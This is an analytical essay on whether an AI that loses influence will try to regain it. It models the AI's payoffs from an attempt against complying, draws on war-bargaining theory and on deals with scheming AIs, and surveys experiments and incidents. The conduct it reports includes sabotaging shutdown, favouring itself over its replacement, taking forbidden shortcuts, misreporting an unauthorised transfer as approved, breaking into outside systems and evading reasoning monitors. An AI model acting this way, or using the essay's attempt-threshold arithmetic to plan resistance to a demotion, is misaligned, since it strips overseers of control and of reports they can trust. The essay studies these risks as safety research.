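Suppose the executives decide on Monday to demote the AI on Friday, and the AI reads the memo. Its chance of success is still 0.5 because nobody has restricted it yet. But complying now leads to a position worth 20 instead of 60, so the threshold has fallen to 0.3. Even if the demotion will be thorough, an attempt before Friday is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, twice as much as complying. The AI had no reason to act before it read the memo, and a thorough demotion would leave it with none after Friday.

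Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and both sides would nearly always be better off with some settlement. Part of his answer is that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep the settlement. His model of preventive war has a rising state and a declining one, with no court or police above them.

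For example, suppose the two states dispute a territory that yields an income of 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so permanent control is worth 10. The winner of a war keeps the territory for good. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.4 from next year on, and a war costs it 2. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to it. Fighting next year would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, so from then on the rising state can keep the peace by giving it 0.2 a year. Even if the rising state also gives up all of this year's income, the declining state gets 1 now and later payments worth 1.8 today, or 2.8 in total. That is less than the 5 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

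Both states lose by this. A permanent split of 0.6 to 0.4 would give the declining state 6 and the rising state 4, whereas war gives the rising state at most 3. The rising state would gladly promise the split, but next year nothing would hold it to the promise. In general, Fearon shows that the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is what war costs the declining state, and δ is the weight on next year's income. In the example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side 0.02.

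The states in this model don't misjudge each other. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it doesn't expect to be attacked later. The AI that reads the memo is in a similar position, and reassurance from the executives would not change that. They may sincerely intend to review the demotion after six months, but once the AI has lost its access, they will have little need to offer it anything.

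Fearon describes two other commitment problems, one about the advantage of striking first and one about concessions that shift later bargaining power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that all three share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. That might be a reason for states to make changes more slowly, but it is doubtful advice for a company, because each small restriction gives the AI notice of the next. A company may also be able to disarm the AI in seconds by closing an account, an option that states rarely have. If the AI first learns of its demotion by finding that its access has gone, it has no time to act beforehand. The danger comes from restrictions that a company announces in advance, phases in over months, or makes predictable by always demoting systems after the same kind of review.

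People can also fall into this trap. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein warn that if humans expect AI systems to grow steadily more powerful, humans become the declining party and have a reason to strike early. For example, a company that expects its next AI to be harder to restrict may hurry to restrict its current one.

### Reasons to wait

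An AI has reason to act soon if its chance of success is shrinking, and to wait if it is growing. The chance could grow because executives who check every figure in the first month may check only one in ten by the end of the year. If the AI's chance is 0.2 now and it expects 0.6 in a year, an attempt today is worth 10, less than the 20 it gets by complying, while an attempt next year would be worth 50. So it complies for now, and a year without an attempt would be little evidence that it won't make one later.

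Waiting also lets the AI learn how closely people are watching, and the executives may reverse the demotion on their own. But companies replace their AI systems often. An AI that expects to be replaced in three months, perhaps by a model with different goals, can't count on having opportunities next year. Expecting this further loss of power restores its motive to act early.

An AI that might regain influence lawfully has a different kind of reason to hold back. Complying includes asking for a review and doing the remaining work well, and its value depends on where that is likely to lead. If the AI gives itself an even chance of getting its old position back this way, complying is worth 40, halfway between 20 and 60. The threshold then rises to 0.5, so an attempt with a 0.4 chance of success is no longer worthwhile. A review procedure could therefore prevent an attempt that would have been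 worthwhile despite the company's safeguards, provided the AI has grounds to think the review is genuine.

The same consideration comes up in the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. One participant objects to predictions of violent or unlawful takeover, citing the drawbacks of taking over, the risk of failure and the likelihood that no single AI will control everything, but concedes that this doesn't address a peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand control to AI systems over time. Another replies that people should also worry about nonviolent means, such as persuasion. The company faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A lawful way to regain influence gives the AI less reason to cheat, but it may return influence to a system that the executives had good reason to distrust.

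### Giving the AI something to lose

Since the threshold rises with C, the company could guard against an attempt and also improve the AI's situation under the restriction, which Carlsmith calls rewarding cooperation. After the careless demotion, with a 0.4 chance of success, complying has to be worth 30 instead of 20 to remove the motive. A reward worth 10 would be enough, if the AI were sure to receive it for complying and only for complying.

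The AI may not believe the offer. If it gives the promise a 50% chance of holding, the reward has to be worth 20. Doubt would be reasonable, because researchers have made false offers to AI systems in experiments, and a later system may well have read about them. Carlsmith suggests setting up a communication channel that nobody ever uses to lie to the AI. He is fairly optimistic about this part, since a capable AI should be good at recognising when an offer is honest. Making the promise binding is harder, because a company controls how it treats an AI this month but can't easily commit its management ten years from now.

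The company may also be unable to tell an AI that complies from one that regains influence by quietly slanting its estimates. The AI that slants its estimates would then collect the reward as well as the influence it regained, so S rises along with C, and the reward has to be worth about 17. If the AI received the reward even after the company caught it, S, C and F would all rise by the same amount and the threshold would not change.

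Carlsmith answers that some benefits favour cooperation even if every AI receives them. Legal protections, for example, would probably mean little to an AI that had overthrown the legal order, so they add more to the value of behaving well than to the value of taking over. This argument works less well for influence over a budget than for a takeover of the world, because an AI that distorts cost estimates leaves the law as it was and would keep its protections. The company would do better to follow his other suggestion and pay for something it can check independently.

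The executives demoted the AI because they couldn't tell what it wanted, so they don't know what offer it would accept. Carlsmith discusses storing a copy of the system and rewarding it later, when researchers can read its motives better. The executives might also offer something useful for almost any purpose, such as money or computing power, though that creates another difficulty.

How much people would have to offer an AI to dissuade it from trying to regain influence depends on what it wants. Carlsmith expects rewards to work best when a modest amount of resources can mostly satisfy the AI's wants. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks that buying off such systems would take a tiny share of all future resources. But if other AI systems were recruiting for an attempt of their own, people might have to outbid them.

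### Buying the truth from a distrusted system

The most developed proposals concern "schemers", AI systems that secretly work against the people who run them. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes bargaining with early schemers in the hope that their help would prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous systems later. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in *Linkpost* (2025) that an AI strong enough to take over probably has no interest in a deal, but a weak, misaligned one may have no better option.

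*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists what people should buy from these AIs: evidence of misalignment, useful work, and a promise not to attempt a takeover. For instance, it suggests asking a scheming AI whose developer has withdrawn it from service to point out where copies of it sabotaged safety research. People can check some evidence on the spot, but they can usually check the promise only in hindsight, so the promise is worth less to them the less they trust the AI.

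The company still doesn't know why the AI's rankings favoured projects that needed the AI's help, so it could try something similar. It could offer a reward for an explanation that points to specific distortions in the old rankings, which staff could check against the archive. This avoids much of the verification problem, because the AI would get the reward only after staff had confirmed the distortions. But the AI could confess to a few harmless distortions and keep quiet about the ones that still work, and an AI with nothing to confess might look for something that would pass as a distortion.

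The taxonomy lists several other obstacles to a deal. Developers might lack the authority to offer what an AI wants, since a private firm can't commit a government or future generations. One commenter expects any government that takes AI risk seriously to strongly disapprove of private negotiations with systems known to be misaligned. If capabilities jump quickly, deals could go from unnecessary, because the developer's controls still work, to useless, because the AI no longer needs anything the developer can offer. And if an AI would be content with something that takes very little to provide, it may be wrong to withhold it for bargaining, but once the AI has it, the developer can't offer it in return for cooperation.

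None of these obstacles necessarily rules out a deal. The taxonomy treats a deal's feasibility roughly as the product of the gains to each side and the credibility of each side's offer. A generous offer can partly make up for low trust, but if any factor is zero, there is no deal. The taxonomy recommends preferring deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that little depends on long-term promises.

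### Rights as a way to make promises hold

Fearon's states fail to settle because no third party enforces their agreements. Salib and Goldstein propose that courts could do this for humans and AI systems. At present the company owns its AI, may alter or delete it, and can take back anything it has promised. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and a human "attack" includes shutting an AI down or retraining it:

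| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. The threat of legal penalties doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects the worst. Complying has become as bad for it as failing, so only its inhibitions still count against an attempt. With the earlier numbers, any chance of success above a threshold of 0.1 would be enough.

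Salib and Goldstein first try giving the AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Suppose this raises the AI's payoff from obeying humans who exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000. But the solution is fragile. If exploiting an obedient AI had been worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, since the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone. The AI would also find the right hard to trust, because everything it gains from the right comes at human expense and humans would be tempted to withdraw it.

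They argue that a right to make contracts is different because trade benefits both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. It would also need the right to own what it earns and to sue people who harm it. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce any number of small bargains. If each bargain is worth 3 to each party, 1,667 of them bring each party 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

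This arithmetic leaves out any preference for having things sooner. Including one can make trade the worse choice no matter how many trades there are, though Salib and Goldstein say it would in general just require more of them. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a thousand trades a year, a party could discount the following year by as much as 45% and still prefer trade, but with one trade a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough. So a long series of trades isn't enough unless the trades are also frequent or large.

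Mutual attack also remains possible. A side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Contract rights make an otherwise irrational peace rational, but only for two sides that trust each other. Fearon is more pessimistic about repeated dealings. He compares some states to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, and argues that the prospect of future dealings can't help if being cheated once means being dead. His gunslingers would rather kill than live in peace, whereas the two sides in Salib and Goldstein's model would lose large gains from trade by attacking.

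That can be true of AI systems only if people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could remain worth buying long after AI systems surpass people at every task, because an AI may still gain by leaving some work to humans and concentrating on what it does best. They accept that this might not hold, and they limit the argument to systems of roughly human ability, broadly understood, which are neither easy to control nor able to overpower humanity at will.

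### When the payment is influence

Even if the AI believed the offer and the company could check its conduct, a reward could still defeat the purpose of the demotion. Suppose the executives guess that the AI favours battery research and guarantee batteries a fixed share of the budget as long as it behaves. The AI no longer needs to scheme for that share. But the guarantee exists only because of what the AI wants, so the company has given back some influence to protect the rest of the restriction. That could be a reasonable trade, since the executives know what they have conceded and can limit it.

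Computing power and money are riskier because they would also help with an attempt. If a grant of computing time adds 15 to the value of complying, it raises the threshold for an attempt from 0.3 to 0.45. But if it also raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5, the attempt is still worthwhile and more likely to succeed. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* classifies payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring, and says that those high on both seem most likely to help an AI pursue a takeover. Payments that the AI uses up quickly are safer, but they appeal mainly to systems with short-term wants, and an ambitious AI would want the influence that the company is trying to withhold.

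Contract and property rights could give an AI less reason to try to regain influence over a company's decisions, but more means of doing so. Salib and Goldstein count it as an advantage that an AI could trade for computing power one unit at a time and so have no need to seize it. An AI with customers elsewhere might also care less about one company's budget. But it would own resources that the company couldn't take away.

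Fearon's example of such a concession is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to cede them, largely because they feared he would use the advantage to press for more, and the two countries went to war although both clearly wished to avoid it. Fearon adds that concessions of this kind lead to war only under restrictive conditions, in which even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes the military odds. Land often meets this condition, and a permanent right to own property might too. Computing time can be divided into small amounts, so a company that chose to compensate an AI with it could hand over a little at a time and stop if the AI began to use it for something else.

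## How AI systems have behaved under restriction

The published experiments test smaller restrictions than the demotion in the example. Researchers block the permitted way of doing a task, withdraw an approval, order an agent to stop, or ask a model whether a newer system should replace it. The tests are usually short, and the agent rarely has an ongoing role to lose.

An agent might break a restriction in such a test for at least four reasons. It may want influence or resources for some purpose beyond the task, it may just be persisting with the task, it may be confused about what it is allowed to do, or it may be playing a role the scenario suggests.

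These explanations predict different behaviour. An agent persisting at a task should ignore shortcuts that don't help with it, and should stop when the task is cancelled. A confused agent should comply once the rule is clear. If an agent is playing a role, its behaviour should depend heavily on how the scenario describes it. Only an agent that wants influence is likely to seek it when the task gives no reason to, and that behaviour would worry the company most.

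### When the permitted route is closed

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might get, each inside a simulated computer system. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is about to run out. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involve using someone else's account, overriding a maintenance hold or interfering with shutdown controls. Some of these, such as acquiring resources and preventing a shutdown, are standard examples of instrumental goals. The researchers included others for comparison.

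Each task ran under eight conditions. In the baseline, a written policy forbids the shortcut and the official procedure works. Each of the other seven announces monitoring, makes the policy vague, raises the stakes, describes the high stakes in existential terms, permits the shortcut, permits it but makes it useless for the task, or keeps it forbidden while blocking the official procedure. Three runs of every combination made 1,680 runs in all.

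Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 (66.3%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it. The published differences between conditions imply that 18 of the 86 runs came from the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, so those runs did not break a rule by taking it.

| Change to the task | Compared with | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
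|---|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Policy vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Stakes critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential terms added | Critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Shortcut useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 per 210 runs. An AI that loses the budget files but still has to finish the annual plan is in a similar situation.

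The agents in these runs lost the means to finish one task and had no earlier influence to regain, so the 15.7 points don't measure how often demoted AIs try to regain influence. In the other 173 runs with a blocked procedure, the scoring found no shortcut, even though the agent had no legitimate way to finish. The researchers also caution that the size of the effect depends on how these tasks block the procedure.

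The agents' persistence at the task best explains the results. When the shortcut was permitted but didn't help with the task, agents almost never took it, although an agent that valued extra resources for their own sake could have taken them without breaking any rule. This is weaker evidence about agents with long-term aims, because nothing they gained in such a short test would have lasted.

Confusion explains less of this behavior. The researchers had AI models review the 86 cases, and the models confirmed that in 83 the agent took a shortcut to complete its task. Before taking the shortcut, the agent had tried the official procedure in 74 of those cases and had opened the policy or another document stating the limit in 69. Opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it, but few of these agents can have been unaware that a limit existed. Role-play also looks like a minor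 factor, since more dramatic stakes made no difference and only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly show an agent suspecting a test.

In two runs of the budget task, the agents were still 500 credits short after taking the permitted steps. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. Some other agents misdescribed what they had done, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, but a company that relies on an AI's reports would be misled either way.

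They also tested three ways to reduce the behaviour in the two Gemini models. With the official procedure blocked, these models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the procedure was blocked, which counted as completing the task. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a company should let a demoted AI close an assignment as impossible.

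### When someone withdraws an approval

An agent that loses permission it once had is in a position closer to a demotion. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models tasks such as updating a record or deploying software. The prompt allowed each change only while its approval and the conditions attached to that approval still held. Partway through a task, the system's owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on.

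The agent received no signal in one version and a factual notice in another. In a third, it had a tool for checking whether its approval still held. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
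| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safeguards refused some of the requests.

Many of the violations in the first column happened because the agent didn't know about the change. In 22 of the 36 cases, nothing the agent could read would have revealed it, so any agent that finished its task would break the rule. In the other 14, the agent's ordinary tools would have shown that something had changed, but four of the models went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases, and Fable did so in 6 of the 11 for which it has results. These models had read the approval once and didn't look again. The checking tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Qwen never did.

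Timely notice of the withdrawal prevented nearly all the unauthorised changes by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet. It prevented fewer by Gemma and Qwen, but 12 of Qwen's 15 violations happened because it had submitted the change along with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. This pattern does not fit well with a wish to keep authority. An agent that valued its approval would have had the most reason to act against the restriction when it learned of the withdrawal, but the more capable models usually stopped then.

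In a set of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro secretly revoked the agent's permission to publish to the live system, so the system refused when the agent tried. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet met this refusal 12 times in total. In 11 cases the agent published to a test area instead, which its instructions suggested and for which it had separate permission. In the other case it published nothing.

The practical lesson for a company is to tell the AI what it may no longer do, and to do so when the restriction takes effect, because advance warning can give the AI a reason to act first. However, these agents lost only the chance to complete one change. An AI that had run a research budget for two years might have more at stake.

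### When the restriction drops out of the notes

An agent on a long job eventually produces more text than it can process at once, so the software running it replaces older material with a summary. The summary may keep the goal but omit the limits on how to pursue it. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when this happens. Across 1,800 runs, they gave five models legitimate jobs in 16 simulated fields, such as handling email, buying supplies and restoring a failed service. Every job could be finished by permitted means.

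The first experiment varied whether the agent's notes contained the restriction, whether a forbidden action was available, and how urgent the job was. There were no violations when no forbidden action was available. When one was available, agents took it in 9.3% of runs if their notes contained the restriction and in 55% if their notes omitted it. Urgency mattered much less, raising the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

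The researchers then combined urgency, a missing restriction and an available forbidden action in ten new fields, and agents broke the restriction in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers restored only the restriction, the rate fell to zero. In four of these fields, agents broke the restriction in 87% of runs when their summary omitted it and in none when their summary kept it, so summarising wasn't harmful in itself.

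In one case, an agent was supposed to prepare to roll back a faulty software release, then wait for the release owner's approval. The agent's summary included the goal and the earlier version to restore, but not the need to wait, and the agent rolled back the release itself.

Motives aren't needed to explain this result, because an agent can't resist a restriction it doesn't know about. The researchers deliberately deleted the restriction, so the 62% figure does not show how often ordinary summaries lose one. Restoring the restriction does not guarantee obedience, since agents whose notes contained it committed 9.3% of the violations in the first experiment.

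The company might not be able to tell from behavior alone whether the AI was trying to regain influence or had lost its record of the restriction. If the note about the demotion disappeared from its working summary, the AI might start allotting computing time again as soon as a team asked. An investigator would need to check what the AI's notes contained at the time before inferring a motive.

### Orders to stop

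The motives behind resistance to shutdown are more disputed. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, describes more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on simple tasks in an environment set to shut down before they finished. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. According to Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, the sabotage rate reached 97% in some cases, even when models were explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

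Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offer a less dramatic explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same test and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model had been told to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and could not do both. Once the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

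Schlatter and colleagues also found that stronger and clearer wording mattered, so the two accounts overlap considerably, but they differ on how much ambiguity can explain. An explicit instruction to allow a shutdown leaves little doubt about what the user wants, and a model that sabotages the shutdown anyway seems to give the task too much weight. Clarity alone also does not easily explain why models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it.

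Neither account requires the model to want influence, or even survival. Like Omohundro's chess player, a model could try to prevent an interruption just because its task is unfinished. Trying to stay in operation whatever the task would show a much broader tendency. Researchers cannot tell the two apart with a test in which shutdown always interrupts a task.

Munirathinam measured separately whether models noticed an order to halt and whether they obeyed it. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, received the order while running a routine health check on a server. They never mentioned it in the 20 trials where it appeared in a command's output, and always acknowledged it in the 20 where it arrived as a message in the conversation. They did not stop in any of the 40 trials, and ran about two and a half more commands on average after the order, roughly the rest of the job. Gemini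 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the order appeared in a command's output.

The same study also showed agents notices forbidding automated access before they had started work. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Gemini was the least likely of the four to stop at the start, but of the three models tested mid-task, it was the only one that usually stopped. Obedience to restrictions doesn't seem to be a single trait that a company could measure once. An agent gains nothing from a health check, so these results are better evidence that agents tend to continue an assigned task than that they seek influence.

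More recent models do better, at least when they can tell who is giving the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop orders into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. The models could check whether an order came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply with 0.8% of orders during software repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, 11.7% on command-line tasks.

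In separate runs where the agents had no way to check the order, Qwen's resistance rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's was 23.0% instead of zero. This suggests much of the resistance came from doubt about who was speaking. Such doubt can be reasonable, because an agent that obeys every stop order will also obey an intruder's. When the researchers planted unauthorised stop orders in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable obeyed one and Qwen none.

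Some models carried on even after confirming that an order was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain every case. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, verified one order and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. In another test, it received a message containing a warning that its budget was nearly used up and an instruction to stop. It treated the warning as a reason to work faster.

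The researchers tried six kinds of order, and on all three sets of tasks models resisted least when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. In the developer sessions, they failed to comply with 0.3% of these orders, compared with 2.7% of plain orders to stop. A system persisting at a task would have reason to treat the two orders differently, but one that wanted to keep running for its own sake would not. The comparison is only suggestive, because violations are rare and the orders also differ in other ways, but it gives some support to cancelling a restricted AI's outstanding assignments as a precaution.

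Models' explanations of their behavior deserve only limited weight. During software repairs, about half of the non-compliant responses included no reason. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses from the developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks like confusion about the controls.

### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a test with no task to finish. They asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace its current AI system with a new one that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same figures twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system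 when it was in that system's role, but recommended the new system when it was in the new system's role.

The rate should be near zero for a model that decides based on the figures. It was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models and reached 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models in the role of the current system brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when in the role of the new system. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, where the right answer is most debatable.

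This resembles the slanted cost estimates that the company has reason to fear, and a model needs no access to anything to do it. It only has to be asked about its own future. But the model is told in the test which system it is, and it may just be arguing for its assigned side, as a student does in a debate. The effect of wording supports that reading. One Qwen model's rate fell from 76.6% to 48.3% when it was asked to put the company's interests first and to 32.1% when it was told to accept replacement. The rate rose to 81.4% when the other system was described as a competitor.

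Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to compare the two systems as outsiders. Models in the role of the new system mostly agreed with these neutral judgements, while the most biased models disagreed with them in the role of the current system. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from resistance to being replaced. This does not rule out role-play, because the new system scored better on average in every scenario. A model that argued for the new system only because it had been given that role would often reach the same answer as a fair judge.

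In a further test, the models judged real systems identified by name. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. A model trying to stay in use should object to both, so this looks more like loyalty to a product line, whatever its source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate, at 3.5%, but it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Its low rate may therefore reflect excessive deference. If so, a company would have little reason to fear the model's ambition, but it could not rely much on the model's advice about whether to replace it.

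Some models also protect other AI systems. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this behaviour, which the researchers call peer preservation. They suggest that models may be imitating the way people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Imitation is a plausible explanation because protecting another system brings a model no obvious influence of its own. If AI systems did reliably protect one another, a company could not safely ask one to supervise another's demotion.

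### From experiments to real systems

Critics usually object that this evidence comes from artificial settings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory. Their judgement that loss of control is "weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious flaws, and is not an estimate of probability.

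None of the reviewed studies earned the top rating for how well its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, so striking results are probably over-represented. However, they note that researchers may have no responsible way to test the most dangerous behaviours under realistic conditions. Most of the experiments described above are newer than those in the review, and several use more ordinary tasks, but they still rely largely on simulated systems.

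In 2026, AI models also broke into real systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses the first three in depth. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

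All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises where a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and outside systems installed it. The models were not defying a clear prohibition, since their restriction was a false statement about their environment and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits.

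Anthropic first explained the incidents as a mixture of confusion and role-play, in which the models mistook real targets for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too simple and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued the task recklessly even when that could do harm.

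To test what the models believed, researchers restarted them from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, although the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown pieces of the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So working on the task for a long time seems to have distorted how the model interpreted the evidence.

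The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, then stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. When researchers replayed that moment, however, it usually carried on. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this case less closely, but the attempt to abort suggests that the model was not intent on completing the task.

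Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. Persistence at a task, made worse by a biased view of the evidence, is again the best explanation. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. Its assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. A mistaken belief that it was offline therefore cannot explain those actions.

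Newer models still misbehave, but less often. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do so on a real system.

Automated monitors that read an AI's written reasoning can miss such behaviour. When Anthropic tested monitors of this kind on transcripts of the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's repeated claim that nothing around it was real.

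## Whether an AI can be built to accept a loss of influence

Since monitors can miss what an AI does, a company would be safer with one that had no inclination to regain influence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes three conditions under which an agent might stay within limits: it values accepting them, its design prevents it from getting round them, or it isn't capable enough to do so. Nobody has demonstrated a design that prevents this in highly capable systems, and limited capability protects people only while it lasts. The remaining option, an AI that values accepting limits, is part of the alignment problem.

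Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what such an AI would have to do:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

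Corrigibility requires more than obedience. Suppose the company's AI discovers after its demotion that a forgotten account still lets it allot computing time. An obedient AI might leave the account alone, but a corrigible one would also report it.

An obvious way to make an AI accept a loss of influence is to penalise it for deceiving people or blocking their access. Soares and colleagues think this is generally unsatisfactory, because the AI keeps its original incentive and now also has a reason to look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, if a company penalised every recommendation about the budget, an AI that wanted batteries funded could skew a cost estimate in their favour. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They would prefer a design in which the incentive never arises.

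### Paying the AI to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues studied a simple case of an AI with a shutdown button. The AI acts, its programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. The AI has one goal for its normal work, and shutting down replaces that goal if the programmers press the button.

The two goals are hard to balance. Suppose the AI expects a utility of 100 from its normal work and 20 from shutting down after the programmers press the shutdown button. It then has a reason to keep them from pressing it, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. If shutting down were worth 150, it would have a reason to make them press it, and might do harm on purpose to alarm them.

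Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, removes both incentives by making up the difference. After a press, the AI's score is

value of shutting down + (N − S)

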